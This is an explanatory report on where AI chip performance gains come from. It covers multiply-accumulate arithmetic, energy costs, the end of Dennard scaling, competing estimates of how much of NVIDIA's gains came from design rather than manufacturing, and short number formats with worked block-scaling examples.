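# Chip design, number formats and specialization as a source of AI hardware gains

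## What is inside an AI chip, and where do its gains come from?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that devotes most of its area and power to the arithmetic of neural networks. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most widely used, and Google designs its own chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's top datacenter GPU doubled every 1.32 years between 2007 and 2025. That is faster than Moore's law, the industry's old rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

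AI chips have improved through both manufacturing and design. Factories learned to make smaller and better transistors, the tiny switches that make up every digital chip, and engineers got more neural-network arithmetic out of the transistors a given factory could make. Telling these gains apart requires some idea of what the chip computes and what resources that takes.

### One operation, billions of times

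A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, write the rule for a single output as

$$y_j = f\Big(\sum_i W_{ij}\,x_i + b\Big)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the inputs, the $W_{ij}$ are the weights (the numbers set during training), $b$ is a constant, and $f$ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With a thousand inputs, the sum takes a thousand multiplications and about as many additions, while $b$ and $f$ take one step each. So nearly all of the work is multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, which engineers call a multiply-accumulate, or MAC.

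Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and run two examples through it together. Each row of the first matrix holds the weights for one output, and each column of the second holds one example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The running total for the top-left answer starts at 0, rises to 5 after the first MAC (1 × 5) and reaches 19 after the second (2 × 7). All four answers together take eight MACs, and each of the eight input numbers is used in two of them. Reuse is much higher at realistic sizes. Two square matrices with 4,096 rows each hold about 34 million numbers in total, and multiplying them takes about 69 billion MACs, with each number used in 4,096 of them. Reuse increases with matrix size because the number of MACs grows with the cube of the matrix's side, while the amount of data grows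 only with the square.

Training relies on the same operation. Sze and colleagues point out that backpropagation, the usual method for calculating how to adjust the weights, is very similar in form to running the network. However, it has to keep intermediate results in memory and generally needs more precise numbers.

### The parts of an accelerator

Google's TPU v5e is a good example because it is so simple. *How to Think About TPUs*, part of the online guide to running large models *How To Scale Your Model*, describes the TPU family. The v5e has four matrix units, each a grid of 128 by 128 MAC circuits. A vector unit handles other operations, such as applying $f$ to each output. A small on-chip memory supplies data to both kinds of unit. Next to the processor, 16 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hold the model's weights. HBM consists of stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary main memory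 of computers. A control core reads the program's instructions and starts the data transfers.

To multiply two matrices, the chip copies a block of each from HBM into the on-chip memory, passes the blocks to the matrix units, collects the results and writes them back. It starts copying the next blocks before it has finished with the current ones. The on-chip memory delivers data about 22 times faster than HBM, but it is far too small to hold a large model.

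An NVIDIA GPU has the same parts, but arranged as many small processors, each with its own control logic, memory and arithmetic units. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe an ordinary GPU core as doing one MAC per clock cycle, the chip's basic time step. In 2017 NVIDIA added a matrix unit called a tensor core, and the first version did 64 MACs per cycle.

Arithmetic takes little of the energy that a processor uses to carry out an instruction. Mark Horowitz of Stanford estimated in 2014 that an add instruction on an ordinary processor uses about 70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), according to a breakdown reproduced in lecture slides from IIT Guwahati. Fetching the instruction from a nearby memory takes 25 picojoules, and reaching the registers, where the processor keeps the numbers in current use, takes another 6. Most of the rest goes to control. A circuit that only adds needs less than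 1 picojoule. The slides of NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) report that a GPU uses 30 picojoules to fetch and decode one instruction and fetch its inputs, compared with 1.5 for the 16-bit multiply-add that the instruction starts. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) reports that fetching and interpreting an instruction takes 10 to 4,000 times as much energy as a simple operation such as an addition.

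Moving data farther also takes more energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit floating-point operation, 0.6 for sending one bit across a chip, and about 5 for reading one bit from DRAM. Reading a 16-bit number from external memory thus takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times the energy of the operation that uses it. The ratio is rough because the figures come from different sources, but only a very large error would change which of the two takes more energy.

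Much of the room for improvement lies in doing more multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) per instruction and per data fetch. One instruction can start thousands of MACs instead of one, and because matrix multiplication reuses each number many times, the chip can fetch a number once and use it in thousands of MACs.

### Bits and number formats

A bit is a 0 or a 1, and *n* bits can form 2ⁿ different patterns. A number format defines which number each pattern represents. INT8, the 8-bit integer format, uses its 256 patterns to represent the whole numbers from −128 to 127.

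Floating point works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, a few give the exponent, and the rest give the digits, called the fraction. The number 6.5, for example, is 1.625 × 2². FP32, the 32-bit format that was long the default for neural networks, has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, while FP16 has 5 and 10. The number of exponent bits determines a format's range, and the number of fraction bits determines its precision. The largest FP16 value is 65,504, while FP32 reaches about 3 × 10³⁸. One of Google's TPU engineers recounts in a talk that the team decided FP16 had too little range for training (Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*). They adopted BF16, which keeps all 8 of FP32's exponent bits and cuts the fraction to 7.

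Numbers with fewer bits need smaller multipliers, take up less memory and use less energy to move. Del Sozzo and colleagues observe that a tensor core's peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves.

### Process nodes and the end of Dennard scaling

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, with a name such as 7 nm or 5 nm (nanometers). The journalist Samuel Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020) that until the mid-1990s, the number matched both the length of the transistor's gate, which controls the current, and half the spacing between wires. Each new node made both about 30% smaller, and since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly a half, about twice as many transistors fitted into the same area. The number no longer matches these dimensions. At the 5 nm node, neighbouring gates are 48 nm apart and neighbouring wires are 36 nm apart. A smaller name still means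 a denser chip, but readers can't work out how much denser from the name alone.

For about thirty years, smaller transistors also used proportionally less power. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and his co-authors worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor, *k*, which is about 1.4 for one node. The energy of one switching event is proportional to the capacitance (how much charge the circuit holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance and voltage each fall by *k*, so the energy falls by *k*³. The transistors also switch *k* times faster, and *k*² times as many fit into the same area. Each node therefore gave *k*³, or nearly three, times as much switching per unit of area for the same power.

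*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) explains why Dennard scaling ended. A transistor turns on above a threshold voltage, and the current that leaks through it when it is off rises exponentially as that threshold falls. So the threshold cannot go much lower, and with a fixed threshold, a lower supply voltage saves energy but makes the circuit slower. From the 130 nm node onward, supply voltages fell slowly, if at all. Jouppi dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004.

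With the voltage fixed, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of *k* while *k*² times as many transistors fit in the same area. A fully active chip at an unchanged clock speed then draws about 1.4 times as much power per unit of area with each new node, and eventually it overheats. Horowitz and colleagues had already described a solution that AI accelerators later adopted. They wrote that restructuring a task to need less computation can change its power by orders of magnitude, more than any other method, and that specialized hardware helps by removing the overhead of a general-purpose circuit.

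### Six ways to improve a chip

| Way to improve a chip | What changes | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Better transistors | More of them fit, and each switches with less energy | Process |
| Larger or multiple dies | Each product contains more silicon | Mixed |
| More power | More circuits run at once, or at a higher clock speed | Mixed |
| Faster memory | More bytes per second reach the arithmetic units | Mixed, largely process |
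| Shorter numbers | Each value takes fewer bits and a smaller multiplier | Design |
| Better-organized circuits | Each MAC carries less overhead for instructions and data movement | Design |

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Lithography machines can print dies only up to a certain size, and NVIDIA's were getting close to that limit. With its Blackwell generation in 2024, the company began joining dies into one GPU, which requires advanced packaging by the manufacturer and a fast link that the designers build between the dies. Advances in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) come mostly from the memory factories, though the chip's designers decide how much of it to attach. Raising a chip's power is hardly a technical advance. NVIDIA's top chip went from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025, and the operator has to supply the electricity and remove the heat.

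Nor are design-side gains independent of the factory. A designer who wants another thousand MAC circuits needs somewhere to put them.

### What counts as a gain

Peak performance is the number of operations per second a chip could do if every arithmetic unit were always busy. The TPU v5e has four grids of 16,384 MAC circuits. Each circuit does two operations per clock cycle, and the chip runs at about 1.5 billion cycles per second, so its peak is 197 trillion operations per second. Delivered performance, the useful work per second on a real task, is lower. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives a range of 20% to 70% of peak for training neural networks.

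Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that move between a chip and its external memory, often limits the chip's speed. The v5e can load about 820 billion bytes per second. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a program must do about 240 operations for every byte it loads to reach the chip's peak. A chatbot serving a single user does only about one, because for each new piece of text it has to load all the weights and use each in one MAC, which with 16-bit weights means two operations for two bytes. The chip then runs at less than half a percent of its peak. Serving about 240 users at once removes most of the shortfall, because each weight is loaded once and used for all of them.

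Extra multipliers would not help the lone user, but the industry has added multipliers faster than memory bandwidth. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data on the top GPU of each year, peak 16-bit performance grew by 68.7% a year and memory bandwidth by 29.6%. Peak figures therefore overstate progress on any task limited by memory bandwidth.

Figures per chip also leave out the chip's price and power use. Over the same years, the launch price of the top GPU rose by 22.7% a year, without adjustment for inflation, and its power use by 8.6%. Performance per watt grew by 55.4% a year. Dividing the growth in performance by the growth in price gives about 37% a year for performance per dollar, a little over half the headline rate. Which measure matters more to a company depends on whether electricity or budget limits it.

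Manufacturing progress looks weakest when measured per dollar. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, argues that the cost of a given area of wafer now rises faster than the number of transistors that fit on it. If so, a transistor on the newest node costs more than one on the previous node, and moving to the newest node makes computing cheaper only if gains in transistor speed or energy efficiency outweigh the higher cost. A design change that gets twice as many MACs out of the same silicon doesn't raise the cost per transistor in this way.

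Engineers have to test a new process node repeatedly on real wafers in a factory, but they can work out much of a new number format or circuit arrangement on computers before anyone makes a chip. If AI systems take over chip research, design-side gains might therefore speed up first, and the better chips would in turn run more AI. The size of this effect depends on how large design-side gains are, and NVIDIA's own account suggests that they are very large. Merritt reports in *Heeding Huang's Law* that the company credits newer process nodes with a factor of only 2.5 in a thousandfold improvement over a decade.

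## How much of the past gain came from design?

The factor of 2.5 comes from Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, who in 2023 split a decade of progress into its causes. He compared the K20X, a 2012 GPU with a peak of 3.94 trillion operations per second (TOPS), with the H100, a 2022 GPU with a peak of about 4,000 TOPS. The peak speed of inference (running a trained network) on a single chip therefore rose about a thousandfold.

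The two figures count different operations. The K20X's figure is for ordinary 32-bit floating point, and NVIDIA did not design that chip for neural networks. The H100's figure is for 8-bit numbers and assumes structured sparsity, in which at least two of every four weights are zero and the chip skips them. Without the skipping, the H100's peak in NVIDIA's slides is 2,000 TOPS.

### NVIDIA's own accounting

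Dally attributes a factor of 16 to shorter number formats, 12.5 to complex instructions (mainly those for tensor cores), 2.5 to better manufacturing and 2 to sparsity. These multiply to exactly 1,000.

Because the factors multiply, their shares have to come from logarithms. If a chip becomes four times faster through two separate doublings, each doubling deserves half the credit, and logarithms give that answer. The share of a factor $f$ in a thousandfold gain is

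$$\text{share} = \frac{\log f}{\log 1000}$$

For number formats, the base-10 logarithm of 16 is 1.2 and that of 1,000 is 3, so the share is 40%.

A year later, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the B200, which reaches 20,000 TOPS with 4-bit numbers, about 5,000 times the K20X's performance twelve years earlier. Dally doubled the factor for number formats, raised the process factor to 3, and added a factor of 2 for die size because the B200 consists of two dies. With these changes, the factors multiply to 4,800.

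| Cause | K20X to H100 | Share | K20X to B200 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16x | 40% | 32x | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x | 37% | 12.5x | 30% |
| Process | 2.5x | 13% | 3x | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2x | 10% | 2x | 8% |
| Die size | – | – | 2x | 8% |

By this account, the manufacturing process contributed about 9.6% a year in both periods, and design accounted for 87% of the first gain and 79% of the second. In his lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally says that NVIDIA "kind of cheated a little bit" by calling two dies one GPU.

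In the same lecture, Dally puts the process factor between 28 nm and 4 nm at 3, measured by performance per watt. He says the spacing between metal wires shrank by a little less than a factor of three, although the node names suggest a factor of seven. The choice of measure matters a great deal, because wires three times closer together leave room for up to nine times as many circuits in the same area, and performance per watt does not count that extra room as a process gain.

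Dally's other large factors also look like energy ratios. Halving the length of a number cuts the energy of a multiplication by a factor of about four, so going from 32 bits to 8 cuts it by about 16. He then says that the step to 4 bits gained "almost 4x" again, which would bring the total to nearly 64, yet he uses 32. For complex instructions, NVIDIA's figures imply that a multiply-accumulate uses about 31.5 picojoules if it needs its own instruction and about 2.2 if it shares one with 63 others. That is a factor of about 14, close to Dally's 12.5.

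Dally seems to have explained a gain in speed mostly with gains in energy efficiency, and the two don't quite match. He estimates that efficiency improved 1,250x over the twelve years. Speed rose four times as much, which implies that the chip's power rose about fourfold. The second die can account for a factor of two. His list has no entry for the other factor of two, so some of the other entries must include it.

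These are also NVIDIA's own figures, and the slides list the factors without the calculations behind them. NVIDIA designs chips but pays other companies to make them, so crediting more of the gain to design makes NVIDIA look better.

Several of the chips in Dally's chart share a node, so part of the gain can be checked without relying on his attribution. The K20X and its successor, the M40, both used 28 nm, and peak speed rose by a factor of 1.7 between them. Dally counts the P100, the V100 and the Quadro RTX 8000 as 16 nm in his lecture, and peak speed rose from 21 to 261 TOPS across those three, a factor of 12. The combined gain with no change of node is a factor of 21, or 44% of the thousandfold gain in logarithmic terms. Larger dies and more power may have contributed to it.

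### Progress at a fixed precision

NVIDIA's supporters call this kind of progress Huang's law, after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Merritt, the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* coined the name and a *Wall Street Journal* column made it popular. The law has no fixed wording, and NVIDIA has updated the numbers as new chips came out. The version it showed at the Computex trade fair in 2024 is a thousandfold gain in eight years, from the P100's 19 trillion operations per second in 2016 to the B200's 20,000 trillion.

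Del Sozzo and colleagues convert this 1,000-fold gain into growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years, but they object to the comparison because the P100's figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the B200's is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. They consider mixing the two questionable for describing past progress and plainly wrong for forecasting, because numbers can't keep getting shorter. In Epoch AI's hardware data, the B200 does about 2,200 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, which is about 116 times the P100's rate.

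Their own method keeps the precision fixed. They collected specifications for 102 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each quantity:

$$\hat{Y} = \alpha e^{\beta t}$$

Here $t$ is the year, and the annual growth rate is $e^{\beta} - 1$. The estimate uses tensor-core speed for GPUs that have tensor cores, and 32-bit speed for GPUs from before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware. Over the whole set, 16-bit performance grew by 62.3% a year, doubling every 1.43 years, while the performance of the best chip of each year doubled every 1.32 years. Counting sparsity raises growth across the whole set to about 73% a year, still only about half the rate of Huang's law.

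Epoch AI's estimates are even lower. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) estimates that 16-bit performance grew 36% a year and credits both manufacturing and specialized design. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, Epoch AI's data cover about 170 accelerators from many companies, including some that few people use. Second, Epoch AI fits separate trends to ordinary cores and tensor cores, so neither trend includes the jump in performance from switching to tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues pool the two types because they compete for space on the same chip.

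| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Huang's law, shortest format, with sparsity | 138% | 0.8 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit, with sparsity | 73% | 1.27 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit, without sparsity | 62% | 1.43 |
| Rahman, 16-bit | 36% | 2.3 |

None of these rates separates design from manufacturing. Fixing the precision at 16 bits removes the gains from going to 8 and 4 bits, but it still includes the gains from tensor cores and larger dies. It also includes the step from 32 bits to 16, because the early GPUs are counted at their 32-bit speed. The 62% is therefore not the rate of gain from manufacturing alone.

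Some of the growth also came from changes that made the chips worse for other users. Scientific simulations, such as climate models, often need 64-bit numbers, and the 64-bit performance of NVIDIA's top chip peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. Del Sozzo and colleagues presume that NVIDIA has shifted transistors from 64-bit arithmetic to shorter formats, which is a design-side gain for AI.

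The gain from one chip generation to the next depends heavily on the measure, as NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, which Huang presented in January 2026, shows. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) compares Rubin's 50 petaflops (50,000 trillion operations per second) with up to 10 for its predecessor, Blackwell, a factor of five. However, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* describes the 50 as a sparse figure, which relies on skipping zeros. Blackwell reaches 20 when it skips zeros too, so the factor falls to 2.5. At 16 bits, NVIDIA lists 4 petaflops for Rubin and about 2.5 for Blackwell, a factor of 1.6, and Rubin also has 1.6 times as many transistors. RTÉ reported that Huang credited a proprietary data format with the larger jump.

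### Comparing formats on the same chip

Modern chips still contain ordinary 32-bit circuits next to their tensor cores. Comparing the two on the same chip isolates much of the design-side gain, because the transistors, die area, power limit and price are the same.

Epoch AI did this for whole trends, starting in about 2016. Compared with plain FP32, tensor cores were on average about 6 times faster with TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format with 19 bits), 11 times faster with 16-bit floating point and 13 times faster with 8-bit integers. Epoch AI concludes that these improvements account for about half of the overall performance gain since they were introduced.

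A rough calculation supports that. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, plain FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, or grew about 20-fold in a decade. If the switch to 8-bit tensor operations adds a factor of 13, its share of the total gain is 46%. When Epoch AI launched its hardware database, it put the growth of raw speed at about 20% a year, which would raise the share to 58%.

The H100 gained far more than the average chip. Epoch AI describes it as 59 times faster with 8-bit integers than with plain FP32, but Epoch's table lists 2,000 trillion operations per second for 8-bit integers and 67 trillion for FP32, a ratio of 30. The higher figure evidently includes sparsity.

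Dally's factors for formats, instructions and sparsity multiply to 400, nearly seven times the factor of 59 found on the H100 itself. The difference comes from the plain FP32 circuits, which use neither short formats nor tensor cores. Their speed rose from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X to 67 trillion on the H100, a factor of 17. Multiplying 17 by 59 gives the same thousandfold total. But Dally attributes only 2.5 of the 17 to the manufacturing process, so his design gains include the remaining factor of about 7.

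Part of the gain came from higher power. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the power draw of top chips rose 8.6% a year, which compounds to a factor of 2.3 over ten years. Bigger dies and denser transistors also made room for more cores, and engineers improved the cores. But power can't explain the whole gain, because in Epoch AI's 2023 data, plain FP32 performance *per watt* doubled every three years, or rose about tenfold in a decade. That is four times Dally's factor of 2.5 for the process. Either engineers made the ordinary circuits about four times more efficient by design, or 2.5 is too low. The K20X and the M40 used the same node, so the gain between them suggests that at least some of the improvement came from design.

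The comparison on a single chip also has a weakness, because NVIDIA built the H100 mainly for tensor operations and could have fitted more FP32 circuits on it. The L40, a more graphics-oriented GPU from the same autumn, reaches about 90 trillion plain FP32 operations per second. Using the L40 as the baseline lowers the H100's advantage with 8-bit integers from 30 times to 22 times.

### Watts, dollars and real workloads

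Power and price also grew more slowly across the whole range of GPUs than among the top chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that power rose by 4.6% a year over all 102 GPUs, partly because a standard plug-in card can draw only about 300 watts. Launch prices rose by 14.8% a year. As a result, 16-bit performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year, slightly faster than for the top chips alone.

Efficiency grew at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers GPUs and TPUs, and Del Sozzo and colleagues put the annual gain for NVIDIA's top chips at 55.4%. If Dally's estimate of 9.6% a year from the process is right, the process supplied between a fifth and a little over a quarter of these gains, and design supplied most of the rest. The process share is larger here than the 13% in Dally's own accounts because these totals exclude gains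 from sparsity and the shortest number formats.

Measuring gains per watt or per dollar generally raises the design share in the same-chip comparison. The H100's 30-fold advantage stays the same, because both speeds are for one chip with one power rating and one price, but the total gain shrinks. From the K20X to the H100, the total gain is about 500-fold without sparsity. Power rose 2.3-fold, so the gain per watt is about 220-fold, and the share of the 30-fold advantage rises from 54% to 63%.

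Prices are a poor guide to engineering, though. NVIDIA rarely publishes them for its datacenter GPUs, so Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the chips out of their calculations per dollar. Epoch AI has since estimated what buyers paid. By its estimate, computing performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation between 2023 and 2025, with hardly any growth until mid-2024 and then a rapid rise as Blackwell chips took over. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits, so that doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as a gain. By this measure, NVIDIA's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 at 5.5 times the price, or 37 times as much performance per dollar.

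The same data put Google's TPU v6e at 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar and the GB300 at 2.3 times. Epoch AI uses the price Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU, while the GB300's price includes NVIDIA's large profit margin, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that Google's engineers did better. A change in margins would change performance per dollar even if neither the design nor the manufacturing improved.

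All of these are peak figures, which NVIDIA calculates at a clock speed that the chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot. NVIDIA's slides also include results from MLPerf, a set of standard tests that time how long a system takes to train well-known models. The H100 was up to 6.7 times faster than its predecessor, the A100, was in its first results two and a half years earlier. But better software had meanwhile made the A100 itself up to 2.5 times faster. If both maxima come from the same test, the new chip contributed a factor of about 2.7, somewhat less than the 3.2-fold rise in peak speed.

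Delivered performance can also grow faster than peak performance. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity, measured by peak 8-bit speed, grew 2.6-fold. Peak speed doesn't reflect improvements in memory, links between chips and software, all of which matter for agents. Neither comparison shows how much of the delivered gain came from chip design.

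### The size of the design share

Comparing the K20X with the H100 gives a cautious estimate of how much design contributed to peak speed. It assumes that manufacturing produced the whole 17-fold rise in plain FP32 speed, and credits design only with the H100's gain over its own plain circuits.

| What counts on the H100 | Total gain over the K20X | Gain over its own plain FP32 | Design share |
|---|---|---|---|
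| 8-bit, with sparsity | 1,000x | 59x | 59% |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 500x | 30x | 54% |
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 250x | 15x | 49% |

Replacing the H100's plain circuits with the L40's in the last row lowers the share to 43%, close to the 44% that came without any change of node and not far below Epoch AI's "about half". Dally's figure is 87%, so these accounts put design's share between a little over 40% and nearly 90%. The low end is probably an underestimate, because it credits manufacturing with every improvement in the ordinary cores and every extra watt, while Dally's figure is probably too high because it gives manufacturing no credit for the extra transistors.

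Most of the disagreement is over the gain of about 7 times in the plain circuits, which makes up 28% of the thousandfold gain. Dally counts it as design, and in the cautious estimate it is manufacturing, but it is really a mixture of both with a good deal of extra electricity. The rest is over whether to count sparsity and 8-bit numbers, which are useful for many inference tasks but not for every model. Even at the low end, short formats and tensor cores made a 2022 chip about 11 times faster at neural-network arithmetic than plain FP32 circuits of the same year.

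## What do smaller number formats gain, and how far can they shrink?

Shorter number formats are the largest item in Dally's accounts, contributing a factor of 16 by 2022 and 32 by 2024. A shorter number needs proportionally less memory and fewer wires, and the multiplier shrinks by much more than that.

### Why short numbers are cheaper

A digital multiplier does long multiplication, multiplying each bit of one number by each bit of the other and adding up the results. Multiplying two 16-bit integers takes 16 × 16 = 256 one-bit products, two 8-bit integers take 64, and two 4-bit integers take 16. Halving the bit width therefore shrinks the multiplier to about a quarter of its size, but only halves storage and data transfers.

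Energy figures for 45 nm circuits, which NVIDIA reproduces in its slides, fit this rule. A 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one takes 0.2, a ratio of 15.5, close to the predicted 16. Addition gains less because an adder handles each pair of corresponding bits only once. A 32-bit addition takes 0.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one takes 0.03.

Reading a 32-bit number from a small on-chip memory takes 5 picojoules, more than the 3.1 picojoules for a multiplication. If the energy of a read falls in proportion to the number's length, one read and one multiplication together take 8.1 picojoules at 32 bits and about 1.5 at 8 bits. This is a 5.6-fold reduction, far less than the 15.5-fold reduction for multiplication alone. As numbers get shorter, moving them takes a larger share of the remaining energy, unless the chip uses each fetched number many times.

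To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit multiplies their digits and adds their exponents. The digits include a leading 1 that isn't stored, because every ordinary number in base-two scientific notation starts with 1. BF16 stores 7 fraction bits, so with the leading 1 it needs an 8-by-8 multiplier, the same size as INT8's.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | One-bit products | In NVIDIA's tensor cores since |
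|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 576 | – |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 121 | 2017 |
| INT8 | – | – | 127 | 64 | 2018 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 64 | 2020 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 16 | 2022 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2024 |

The names in brackets give the number of exponent and fraction bits (M stands for mantissa, another word for the fraction). The circuit areas in NVIDIA's slides fit the table well. An FP32 multiplier takes up 4.7 times as much space as an FP16 one, and the table's value for FP32 (576) is 4.8 times its value for FP16 (121).

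INT8 has no exponent, so its values are evenly spaced. That works for many trained networks because engineers can measure beforehand how large the numbers get. FP8 restores the exponent and also comes in a version called E5M2, which has more range but only two fraction bits. FP4 has only 16 possible bit patterns and is of little use for large networks without the scale factors described below.

### Why peak speed usually only doubles

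Halving the length of the numbers cuts the one-bit products in each multiplication to a quarter, which suggests that a chip could do four times as many operations, but the peak speed of tensor cores usually only doubles. The likely reason is the supply of data. The wires into a matrix unit carry a fixed number of bits per cycle, so numbers half as long arrive at twice the rate and keep twice as many multipliers busy. The 5 nm test chip in NVIDIA's slides fits this pattern, with 512 MACs per cycle at 8 bits and 1,024 at 4 bits. The adders also shrink much less than the multipliers, because the running totals don't get shorter. Blackwell's tensor cores, for example, add up 4-bit products in higher precision and deliver the result in FP32.

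Twice as many multipliers, each a quarter of the size, take up half the space of the originals. Designers can use the other half, as recent NVIDIA chips show. The speeds below are in petaflops and exclude gains from sparsity.

| GPU | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2.5 | 5 | 15 |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |

Blackwell Ultra, also sold as the B300, is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. According to NVIDIA, it has the same manufacturing process and number of transistors (208 billion) as Blackwell. Its 50% speed gain over Blackwell at 4 bits therefore comes from its design, apart from the effect of raising maximum power from 1,200 to 1,400 watts. Per watt, the gain is about 29%.

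Blackwell Ultra's faster 4-bit arithmetic came with much slower INT8 and 64-bit arithmetic, which hurts users who rely on those formats. In NVIDIA's specifications for systems with eight GPUs, INT8 speed fell from 72 thousand trillion operations per second on Blackwell to 3 thousand trillion on Blackwell Ultra, and 64-bit speed fell from 296 trillion to 10 trillion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* also describes this as a trade-off.

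On Rubin, 4-bit arithmetic is again twice as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, but 8-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, according to NVIDIA's specifications. The gain in peak speed from halving the number of bits therefore depends partly on which formats the designers favour.

### How block scaling works

The only positive numbers FP4 can represent are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The numbers in a neural network cover a far wider range, so they need rescaling before conversion. If engineers used one scale factor for a whole tensor (an array of numbers, such as all the weights of a layer), a single large value could cause many smaller ones to round to zero. For example, if the largest weight is 300, the scale factor has to be 50 for it to fit, and every weight below 12.5 in magnitude rounds to zero.

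Block scaling gives each small group of numbers its own scale factor, so a large value affects only the other values in its group. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware standards, set out a family of such formats in its *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*. *Microscaling Data Formats* (2023) lists the 4-bit member, MXFP4, as having blocks of 32 values that share an 8-bit scale factor, which can only be a power of two. NVIDIA's format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 values and an FP8 scale factor with three fraction bits.

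Take a block whose largest value is 3.3 and follow four of its members: 3.3, 1.7, −0.9 and 0.2.

1. Divide the largest value by 6, the largest number in FP4. This gives an ideal scale factor of 0.55.
2. Round the scale factor to one that the format allows. In MXFP4 the neighbouring powers of two are 0.5 and 1. NVIDIA rounds up to 1, because with 0.5 the largest value would become 6.6 and no longer fit. In NVFP4 the nearest choice is 0.5625.
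3. Divide every value in the block by the scale factor and round it to the nearest FP4 number.
4. Store the 4-bit numbers and the one scale factor. Multiplying them gives the decoded values.

| Original | MXFP4 number | Decoded | NVFP4 number | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.375 |
| 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.688 |
| −0.9 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.844 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.281 |

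The average error is 0.2 with MXFP4 and about 0.06 with NVFP4. MXFP4 never uses the numbers 4 and 6 in this block because its scale factor is almost twice as large as it needs to be. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a study by NVIDIA's researchers, lists this waste among MXFP4's main weaknesses. This example was chosen to show the waste, and the difference in error is smaller when the ideal scale factor is just below a power of two.

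NVFP4's scale factors are more precise but have a narrower range, because this type of FP8 number cannot exceed 448. The format therefore adds one FP32 scale factor for the whole tensor, which maps the tensor's largest value to 6 × 448 = 2,688. The worked example assumes that this factor is 1.

The chip does not have to decode the values before multiplying them. For two blocks $x$ and $y$ with scale factors $s_x$ and $s_y$, the tensor core calculates

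$$s_x\, s_y \sum_{k=1}^{16} x_k\, y_k$$

so it does 16 cheap 4-bit MACs and then applies the scale factors once to the sum. This costs little energy. NVIDIA's 5 nm test chip used a similar method, with a scale factor for each short vector, and the extra circuits added 0.8% to its energy use.

Scale factors also take up memory. With an 8-bit scale factor per block, the effective length is

$$\text{bits per value} = 4 + \frac{8}{\text{block size}}$$

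which gives 4.25 bits for MXFP4 and 4.5 for NVFP4. The FP32 factor adds practically nothing, because thousands or millions of values share it. NVFP4 thus needs 3.6 times less memory than a 16-bit format and 1.8 times less than plain FP8, in line with the savings that NVIDIA advertises.

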